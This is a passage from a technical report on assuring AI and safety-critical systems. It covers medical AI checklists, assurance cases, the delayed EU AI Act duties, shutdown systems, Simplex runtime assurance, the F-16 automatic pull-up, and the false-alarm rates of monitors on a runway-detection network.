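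*The ML Test Score* also dates from a time when companies usually trained the models they used. A company that builds a product on somebody else's language model can still test its own software and prepare to switch versions, but it can't inspect the training data or the code that processed them.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023; published in the BMJ in 2025) gives a 30-item list for medical AI, organized under six principles and a general heading.

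| Principle (number of items) | What an honest user would find | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (3) | The tool misses more cases in one recorded group than in another | Poor results in a group that nobody recorded |
| Universality (4) | The tool works only at the hospital that built it | A local test with too few sick patients |
| Traceability (6) | There are no logs or audits, or no one is responsible for errors | Wrong outputs that look plausible |
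| Usability (5) | Staff lack training, or the tool doesn't help them | Staff who approve outputs without really checking them |
| Robustness (3) | The tool fails on images from a known type of scanner | Variation that nobody thought of |
| Explainability (2) | Users misunderstand the tool's explanations | A convincing explanation of a wrong answer |
| General (7) | There is no evaluation plan or privacy protection | A weak plan |

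FUTURE-AI is the most likely to help the hospital find the drain problem, mainly because several of its items involve clinicians in the evaluation. A radiologist who studies whether the tool is useful in practice may notice that many of the patients it flags are already being treated.

A hospital can complete some checklist items, such as a local evaluation of the tool, with very little evidence. If 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, a local test on 500 images will include about five cases. A tool that misses 30% of collapsed lungs would still find all five about one time in six, and the hospital could record a perfect result.

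The fairness items also have a gap. Lekadir and colleagues "highly recommend" that developers of tools for clinical use evaluate bias, but only "recommend" that they collect the patient information this requires, such as ethnicity. The evaluation applies "when possible", so a team without the information can skip it. Even with the information, a team can test the wrong groups. The *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio, Stark and colleagues warns that looking at each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to more than one. For example, suppose a tool misses 15% of cases among older women and younger men but 5% among older men and younger women. If the four groups have the same number of cases, the miss rate is 10% for women, men, older people and younger people, so the tool looks fair.

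Writing a checklist by consensus may make this kind of vagueness more likely. The FUTURE-AI group grew to 117 experts from 50 countries, who refined the items over two years and approved each one with less than 5% disagreement. They discarded items that drew strong objections, especially those that prescribed a specific method. They also dropped a proposal for third parties to carry out the clinical evaluation, because many members thought it impractical at scale, particularly where resources are limited. These choices are understandable for a list meant to work everywhere, but a specific method is easier to check than a general principle, and an outside evaluator has less reason to be lenient.

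### Do organisations follow the lists?

In a 2020 study, Madaio and colleagues used interviews and workshops to design a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Most participants liked the idea. Fairness work at their companies usually depended on a few enthusiasts, including one self-described "annoying squeaky wheel", and people worried that raising problems would hurt their careers. A formal list would give them an official reason to speak up. One participant recalled that teams used to ship products with accessibility problems but now hold those products back.

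The same practitioners expected colleagues to game the list by aiming for numerical targets without making the product fairer, or by doing the minimum needed to tick each box. One recalled that people who completed security checklists had wrongly assumed their software was secure. Others doubted that they could do some of the items. Many teams tracked speed, revenue and user numbers after launch but had no process for tracking fairness. A later paper, Madaio, Chen and colleagues' *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, discusses how general-purpose lists often lack the detail a particular team needs.

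The participants had agreed to spend an hour or more talking about fairness, so they were probably more sympathetic than most of their colleagues. They were also describing what they expected from a checklist they hadn't yet used at work.

Audits of actual practice are less encouraging. In *Completeness of Reporting of Clinical Prediction Models Developed Using Supervised Machine Learning*, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 medical papers against TRIPOD, a standard list of what such papers should report. The median paper covered 39% of the items. Some researchers may have done the work without reporting it, but a hospital can't tell from the paper.

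A legal requirement doesn't guarantee compliance either. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers may have been exempt, because the law covers only tools that replace or largely determine a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

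Hospitals report doing better. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had evaluated it for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that developed their own models were more likely to do so. The hospitals that skip local tests therefore tend to have less money, and they often buy a model from the company that supplies their patient records system. The survey didn't measure how good the tests were, so a hospital that had tried the X-ray tool on only five patients with collapsed lungs could answer yes.

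None of this research measured whether systems built or bought with a list made fewer errors or hurt fewer people. As in surgery, comparing users with non-users would mislead, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt a list. A better test would follow the trial with simulated surgical emergencies. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of AI projects, such as mislabelled data or a model that recognises chest drains instead of disease, give the list to a random half of the review teams, and count the faults each team finds. My best guess is that the list would help a lot with missing tests but little with subtle faults in the data.

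### Assurance cases

A checklist leaves the user to work out how the items together make a system safe. In an assurance case, the developer has to explain this in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required assurance cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, and UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, is built around them.

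*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) applies the idea to AI. It defines assurance as justifying a claim that a system will never, or only very rarely, cause certain harms, for example no more than once in a million uses. Testing alone can rarely support such a claim. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes about three million failure-free tests, and the tests must resemble real use.

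Engineers of aircraft and railways fill the gap by understanding in detail how their systems work. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, because a model's workings emerge from training and are opaque. They therefore advise developers to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components whose reliability they can justify. This isn't always possible, because some safeguards, such as a car's fog detector, may need machine learning themselves.

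The X-ray tool shows what such an argument adds to a checklist. Suppose the hospital uses the tool to decide which images radiologists read first, and requires them to read every image within four hours. The hospital wants to claim that no more than 1 in 10,000 X-rays will both show a collapsed lung and wait more than four hours. If 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung and radiologists read flagged images at once, the case might look like this.

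| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs, or 5 in every 10,000 X-rays | A local test | Does this hold for patients without a chest drain? |
| Radiologists read at least 80% of the missed ones within four hours | Records of reading times | Do missed cases wait longer than other images? |
| At most 1 in 10,000 X-rays shows a collapsed lung and waits too long | 5 × 20% = 1 | Are there other causes of delay? |

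A hospital with a checklist could tick "local evaluation", "human oversight" and "logging" and stop there, but the case requires numbers. To support the first claim with 95% confidence, the hospital needs to test at least 59 collapsed lungs with no misses, or about 5,900 ordinary X-rays. The earlier test included five collapsed lungs.

The second claim can fail even if the records show that only 10% of images wait more than four hours. Radiologists read the images in the order of the tool's scores, so the late ones are those with the lowest scores, and a missed collapsed lung is more likely than most images to be among them. If 30% of the missed cases are late, the result is 1.5 in 10,000, and the claim fails. Each item on the list was in order, and the problem came from how the tool and the deadline interacted. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many disasters, including Three Mile Island and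 the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved such interactions.

An assurance case can still be wrong, and the best-known objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and recommended that analysts try to show how the system could be dangerous instead. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the case largely as paperwork. He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed in other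 work that developers record every serious doubt and show how they resolved it. The last column in the table is for this, but it helps only if somebody raises the right doubts.

A safety case can omit a hazard as easily as a checklist can, and it takes far more work to write and review. The regulator or buyer needs enough expertise to find the weak step in a long argument. With AI, evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. The numbers can also look more certain than they are. The hospital's figure of 30%, for example, might come from a handful of cases.

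For a low-risk tool, a short checklist is probably a better use of a team's time than an assurance case. When an error could kill people, the extra work of an assurance case is easier to justify, provided that an independent reviewer looks for flaws in its argument.

### What the law requires

The NIST framework remains voluntary in the United States. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary. Organisations can be certified under it, but the certificate covers their processes and doesn't establish that any particular model is accurate.

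The EU's AI Act turns many best-practice items into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, document the design, keep logs, write instructions, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Their training data must be "sufficiently representative", which developers have to judge for themselves, as they do with the voluntary lists. Organisations that use the systems must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). The Act doesn't require an assurance case, and for most of the uses it lists outside biometrics, providers assess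 their own compliance.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The X-ray tool would normally belong to the later group, although medical device law already applies to it.

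A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, one of the routes into the high-risk category. The definition now depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, so a system meant only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count.

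The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026 and are still developing the others. The first covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work.

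Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who wanted stricter rules could also object to the delay. Providers have at least another year before the duties apply, and they still lack most of the standards meant to explain how to meet them.

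## What can fixed rules and independent shutdown systems guarantee?

A fixed rule can guarantee that a machine stays out of a particular dangerous state if someone has identified that state in advance, working sensors can measure how close the machine is to it, and there is a reliable way to avoid it. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the rest of the machine is, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby want such simple components around machine learning. Images and text seldom meet these conditions, so rules can guarantee much less about them.

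### Interlocks and shutdown systems

The simplest such rule is an interlock, which prevents two states from occurring at the same time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift that can't move with its doors open or open its doors while moving.

Chemical plants use a more elaborate version called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensor, logic unit and actuator, separate from the equipment that normally runs the plant. Suppose the pressure in a vessel is rising and could burst it. A pressure transmitter sends its reading to the logic unit. If the reading is above a fixed limit, the logic unit cuts the power that holds a valve open, and a spring closes the valve. The separation is important because a fault in the ordinary control system may have caused the rise in pressure, and a shutdown system that used the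 same sensor or computer might have the same fault.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For systems that rarely have to act, each level specifies a range for the average probability of failure on demand.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Average demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
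| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation from an industry group, works through an example with three pressure transmitters, any two of which can trigger a shutdown, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The equipment's diagnostics detect some faults at once, and staff repair them within hours or days. Other faults stay hidden until a test or an emergency.

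In the example, each valve assembly develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 2.1 per million hours, so it has about a 1.8% chance of failing in a given year. With yearly tests, a fault goes undetected for six months on average, so a given valve has about a 0.9% chance of being stuck at a random moment. After ten years without a test, the chance would be about 17%.

The presentation assumes that 10% of hidden valve failures have a cause that affects both valves, such as dirt in the pipe or a repeated maintenance mistake. Those failures alone would leave both valves stuck about once in 1,100 demands. If the valves failed independently, both would be stuck only about once in 9,000 demands, so shared causes account for most of the risk from the valves.

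The whole system fails about once in 777 demands, which puts it at level 2. The valves contribute about four fifths of that risk and the logic unit almost none. For the same hardware, the calculated failure rate rises to one in 717 if the calculation assumes more failures from shared causes among the transmitters, and to one in 295 if it assumes the yearly tests are imperfect. For example, a test that closes the valve and times it won't detect a leak through the closed valve, and leaks make up 15% of the valve failures in the presentation's data.

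These figures cover only random hardware failures. A software mistake is present in every copy of the program, so adding a second identical computer doesn't protect against it. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, cites experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where such mistakes are the main concern about common-cause failures, which disable several systems at once. The established defence is to use computers of different designs. Because failure rates don't account for software mistakes, IEC 61508 also has requirements for how engineers specify, write and check safety software.

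### Guarding an untrusted controller

Closing a valve usually makes a plant safe. A moving vehicle is harder to protect, because by the time it reaches a limit it may be too late to stop. Runtime assurance deals with this by checking whether a safe way out still exists. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It works as a repeating cycle:

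1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the boundary with a car approaching a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but nothing can save it. The monitor therefore has to check speed as well as distance. A car that can brake at *a* metres per second squared can stop within *d* metres if its speed *v* satisfies

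*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the wall is 50 metres away, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is 28.3 metres per second. Suppose the car is travelling at 28, and the neural network outputs a command to hold that speed for another tenth of a second. The car would then be 47.2 metres from the wall, where the limit is 27.5, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller brakes.

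The proof that this works is simple. The car starts in a state from which it can stop before the wall. The monitor accepts an action only if it leads to another such state. If the monitor rejects an action, the car brakes instead, and a car that can stop in time by braking can still do so a moment later. The car therefore never hits the wall, whatever the network proposes.

This proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network, and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining the network. The network itself is no more reliable than before. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit a learned controller's authority without having to verify the controller.

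The backup also has to leave the system in a safe state. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might make it circle in clear air. A spacecraft's backup might put it in a safe orbit.

Engineers can calculate the boundary in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation. Calculating it in advance is difficult for complex machines and usually gives a boundary that is stricter than necessary. Simulation works better with complex machines and changing surroundings, but small prediction errors can grow as the manoeuvre gets longer.

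In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested a backup system on a motorised pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they used the mathematics of stability to estimate the positions and speeds from which a simple controller could recover. They considered it too difficult to write equations for every situation that would be unsafe for the rover, so they used cruder limits on its speed and distance from obstacles. They also isolated the safety functions from the neural network, which ran on the same chip, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side wouldn't disable them. The backup prevented faults caused by the learned components in both machines, although a pendulum and a rover are much easier to protect than a car in traffic.

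### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

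Here the pilot is the untrusted controller. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, then compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the computer carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. The designers chose a single manoeuvre that they could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

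The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system doesn't act during refuelling, for example, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up. Interference matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

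To find out when pilots would welcome an automatic pull-up, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that an automatic recovery isn't a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could work, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

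Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force, that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the earlier arithmetic for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 560.

The Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in 2014 and expected it to save ten lives over the fleet's remaining service. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page already credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, but a save is easier to verify than most safety claims. In the Arizona case, the instructor didn't know at first whether the student had woken up and recovered by himself, but the cockpit recording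 settled the question.

This is direct evidence of prevented deaths, which few safeguards have. It doesn't give a miss rate, which would require counting how often equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. By those figures, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths, though this has not been measured.

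### Rules that check information

Rules can also check records. Suppose a doctor orders clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a patient who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. The ordering software looks up the pair in a table of drug interactions, finds that the antibiotic can raise simvastatin to levels that damage muscle, and displays a warning or blocks the order. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, and the software can check them all in an instant.

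The software will miss a harmful pair of drugs if nobody has entered it in the table, or if the patient bought one of the drugs without a prescription. If the table doesn't include dose or length of treatment, the software will also warn about many combinations that are harmless for the patient, which is one reason clinicians override so many alerts.

Financial firms apply similar checks to orders before they reach an exchange. A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have such checks. Suppose a firm caps each order at $5 million, and a trader means to buy 10,000 shares at $40. If the trader types 1,000,000, the order comes to $40 million and the software blocks it. If the trader types 100,000, the order is still ten times too large, but it goes through because it comes to only $4 million. A faulty trading program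 could also send a thousand orders of $40,000 each without exceeding the cap, so firms limit the running total as well.

The cap guarantees that no single order above $5 million leaves the firm. It can't guarantee that an order is what the trader intended, because the software doesn't measure intent. Blocking an order can also be unsafe. The patient may urgently need the antibiotic, and a firm may be unable to sell shares that are losing value.

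Adding more rules creates new problems. In the 1980s many companies built "expert systems", programs that drew conclusions from large collections of rules. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that individually reasonable rules could contradict one another or leave gaps, which they consider one reason expert systems fell out of favour.

### Where the guarantee ends

A rule protects only against the hazards its designers specified. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at junctions. A US government study sorted crashes into 37 categories, and some hazards don't involve a crash. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which self-driving taxis obstructed emergency crews, which a collision check would not have detected.

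*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another omission in runtime monitoring. Most vehicle monitors check for collisions and road boundaries, but a manoeuvre can pass both checks and still leave the vehicle unable to reach a required checkpoint.

Sometimes a machine can't satisfy two rules at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft avoids the ground but may cross the boundary.

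The proof also holds only if the designers have described the machine correctly. If the road in the earlier example is wet, the car might brake at only 5 metres per second squared. It would then need 78 metres to stop from 28 metres per second, and would hit the wall at about 17 metres per second. Engineers can assume wet-road braking at all times, but this lowers the permitted speed 50 metres from the wall from 28.3 to 22.4 metres per second, even on a dry day.

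Sensors are another weak point. In May 2023 an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, while climbing into cloud. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the main horizon display then gave false readings with no sign of a fault. The pilot became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet, with minor injuries. When the power failed, the aircraft's systems had recorded a failure of Auto GCAS, and the pilot had also lost the use of a manual recovery function.

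The designers had good reason to stop Auto GCAS from acting on bad data. If it misjudged which way was up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An automatic system that acts on a faulty sensor can cause a crash, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. But in South Korea, the electrical fault that confused the pilot also disabled Auto GCAS, which was designed to protect pilots in that state.

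### Images and language

Pressure and altitude are numbers, so engineers can write a limit for them. The National Academies report gives a harder case, which is specifying that there is a car in an image. The rule would have to work on the brightness and colour of pixels, and cars come in every colour, at every angle, often half hidden behind something else. Developers use labelled examples because they can't write this rule, and the examples never cover every possible image. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) points out that this makes verification difficult, because engineers normally verify software by comparing its behaviour with a specification, and here they have no explicit one.

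Word filters have the same problem. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on what the question means and who is asking, and a list of banned words can't detect either. For example, a filter that blocks "lethal dose" will stop a nurse checking a prescription but miss someone who asks how many tablets would be too many.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what they measure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians as it would on a public road.

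A simple guard for a car on an ordinary road could use laser measurements to detect something solid ahead without identifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) develops this general approach by applying the Simplex architecture to perception, whereas earlier versions mostly guarded the controls.

A similar approach is possible for software agents that use language models. It is hard to write a rule that judges whether an agent's reasoning is sound, but easy to write one that stops it from paying out more than $500 or deleting files outside a given folder. In *GURU*, learned agents propose actions, validated conventional programs provide the trusted alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. Such limits still depend on assumptions about the world. Kroll and Berzins accept that engineers may be able to prove that all behaviour within certain bounds is safe, but warn that the assumptions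 behind the proof are hard to check and may stop being true.

Functional safety standards, which cover shutdown systems and similar protection, have only partly adapted to machine learning. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more permissive. It sorts AI techniques into three groups: those that developers can assess under existing standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. The report's guidance is not binding.

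According to *GURU*, European and American aviation guidance puts learned components through a development process with independent verification, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still writing a joint standard for that process. The US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. These approaches do not prove that an image classifier will recognise any given pedestrian.

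### Are rules too rigid?

Critics usually complain that fixed rules intervene too early, too abruptly or in the wrong cases. Bloomfield and Rushby take this complaint seriously, noting that a simple emergency braking system may react so readily that the car's main software has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brakes. They see an awkward choice between crude guards that engineers can verify and more capable guards, based on machine learning, that engineers can't yet verify.

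Better engineering can reduce the rigidity. A Simplex monitor can give the untrusted controller only as much freedom as the backup's proven safe region allows. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave the untrusted controller more room by having a path-following mobile robot construct this region for its current situation and choose among several backup controllers. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. Auto GCAS is also less intrusive than its fixed manoeuvre might suggest, because its designers studied when pilots would want it to act.

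The main argument for rules is that people can inspect them, test them and prove how they behave. A pharmacist can read a rule that sets a maximum dose of 1.5 mg per kilogram and object to it before anyone installs it. A tester can try orders just below, at and just above the limit. Researchers can also test a learned detector on past orders, and it may catch errors that no rule describes. But good results on those orders are weaker evidence of how it will handle an unusual order next year.

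Bloomfield and Rushby give rough estimates of the value of inspection. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. But if engineers have also examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the system will probably run for another 10*n* hours without failing. Engineers can reach that kind of confidence for a small set of rules, but not at present for a large neural network.

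A proof shows only that the software follows the rule, and the rule may be wrong for the case. A limit of 1.5 mg per kilogram would have saved the patient who received conventional amphotericin B, but it would block every correct dose of the drug's lipid forms.

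## How well can monitors tell when a model is wrong?

Runtime monitors catch some of a model's errors, but they usually reject many correct answers too, and their error rates change when conditions change. They are much better at detecting obvious anomalies, such as a noisy camera or a stopped data feed, than a model's mistakes on ordinary-looking cases.

Monitoring is difficult because a monitor has to check a model's answer without having the correct one. No sensor measures whether a neural network has located the runway correctly, for example, so monitors rely on indirect signs.

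### Three signs of trouble

Some monitors check whether the system is working in the conditions it was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain. In the runway-detection study by Dario and colleagues, the aircraft must be within a cone of normal landing approaches. For example, it must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with its wings within 10 degrees of level. Satellite navigation and motion sensors can supply these figures, so the monitor is a fixed rule that engineers can verify. However, it can check only conditions that are measured. The domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor ignored the weather because the images came without weather records.

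Out-of-distribution monitors compare the input with the model's training data. The simple version in the runway study checks brightness and three other measures of each image. These describe how an image looks overall but not what is in it, so a road that resembles a runway would pass. More complex monitors use a second neural network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images. This network tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the copy differs greatly from the original.

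Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs of error in the model itself. The simplest sign is a low confidence score, although neural networks are often confident when they are wrong. Engineers can also train several models and look for disagreement, or check whether successive answers make sense together. For example, a runway that disappears for one video frame and then returns is suspicious. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer of a runway-detection network whenever it found a runway correctly in training, grouped similar values, and worked out the range that each group covered. Their monitor rejects a new detection if its values fall outside all of these ranges.

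### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. If engineers train a runway detector only on summer images, it may still find a runway between snowy fields, because the painted markings look the same. It may also miss a runway in an ordinary summer image. A monitor that perfectly identified unfamiliar inputs would reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one.

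*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that models even get some of their training examples wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that ranking monitors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs doesn't identify the one that catches the most errors. They recommend testing monitors on the model's wrong answers instead.

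Many monitors use a model's uncertainty or its internal features to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise such methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. For example, a model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs may be unsure about a small, pointy-eared dog, although it has seen many such dogs. It may also be sure that a fox is a dog, because the features that separate dogs from cats put the fox firmly among the dogs. Li and colleagues argue that such methods can't avoid some of these errors, and that larger models and more data don't fix the mismatch between what the methods measure and unfamiliarity.

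Rejecting unfamiliar inputs may still be sensible even when the model gets most of them right, because nobody knows how often a model fails in conditions where it hasn't been tested. Whether to do so depends on how many correct answers it would discard.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained a small image network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one in the wrong place, or found the runway but outlined it inaccurately. An outline counted as accurate if the area it shared with the correct outline was at least 70% of the total area the two covered.

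The table shows what each monitor did. The last column is the positive predictive value, calculated from the other figures.

| Monitor | Wrong and accepted (% of all images) | Right but rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operational design domain | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
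| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Only the monitor that used the network's internal values clearly picked out errors. The network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be errors. The first two monitors barely beat that rate, by a margin that chance could explain. Each monitor alone removed a similar amount of hazard, between 4.0 and 4.6 percentage points, so hazard reduction doesn't show this difference.

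Together, the three monitors stopped about half of the network's errors but rejected 39% of the images it had read correctly. The network had still misread 17.7% of the images they accepted, so a pilot who saw only the accepted detections would have had little more reason to trust them than before. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much of the system's output for safety-critical use.

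On these images, the check on landing conditions was a poor guide to whether the network was right. The check may still be useful for its intended purpose, which is to keep the system within the conditions that engineers have tested. If an aircraft were far outside those conditions, the network might make much worse errors than any in this test set.

### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then damaged the same images with fog, noise, blur or excess brightness, each at three levels of severity. They left out the monitor of landing conditions, because damage to an image doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position. The table gives some of the results for the other two monitors, as percentages of all images.

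| Images | Wrong with no monitor | Out-of-distribution: wrong and accepted | Out-of-distribution: right but rejected | Out-of-model-scope: wrong and accepted | Out-of-model-scope: right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
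| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |

Which monitor did better depended on how noisy the images were. On the original images, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught as many errors as the out-of-distribution monitor, with fewer than half as many false alarms. In heavy noise, it missed 94% of errors, while the out-of-distribution monitor missed none.

However, the out-of-distribution monitor achieved this by rejecting every image, which is reasonable when the network is wrong four times in five. In heavy fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's errors, but the monitor rejected about as many images as before, presumably because this blur hardly changed the monitor's four measures.

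The out-of-model-scope monitor did worse than chance in heavy noise. The model was wrong on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 82% of all images. This is probably in part because the monitor examines the internal values behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first, then using the model's internal values to judge the rest.

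### Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which they raise an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to choose it so that the false alarm rate stays at or below a stated figure. An engineer collects scores from *n* cases that the system handled correctly and that nobody used to build the monitor, then sorts them from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score in position

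*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm for any score above the threshold.

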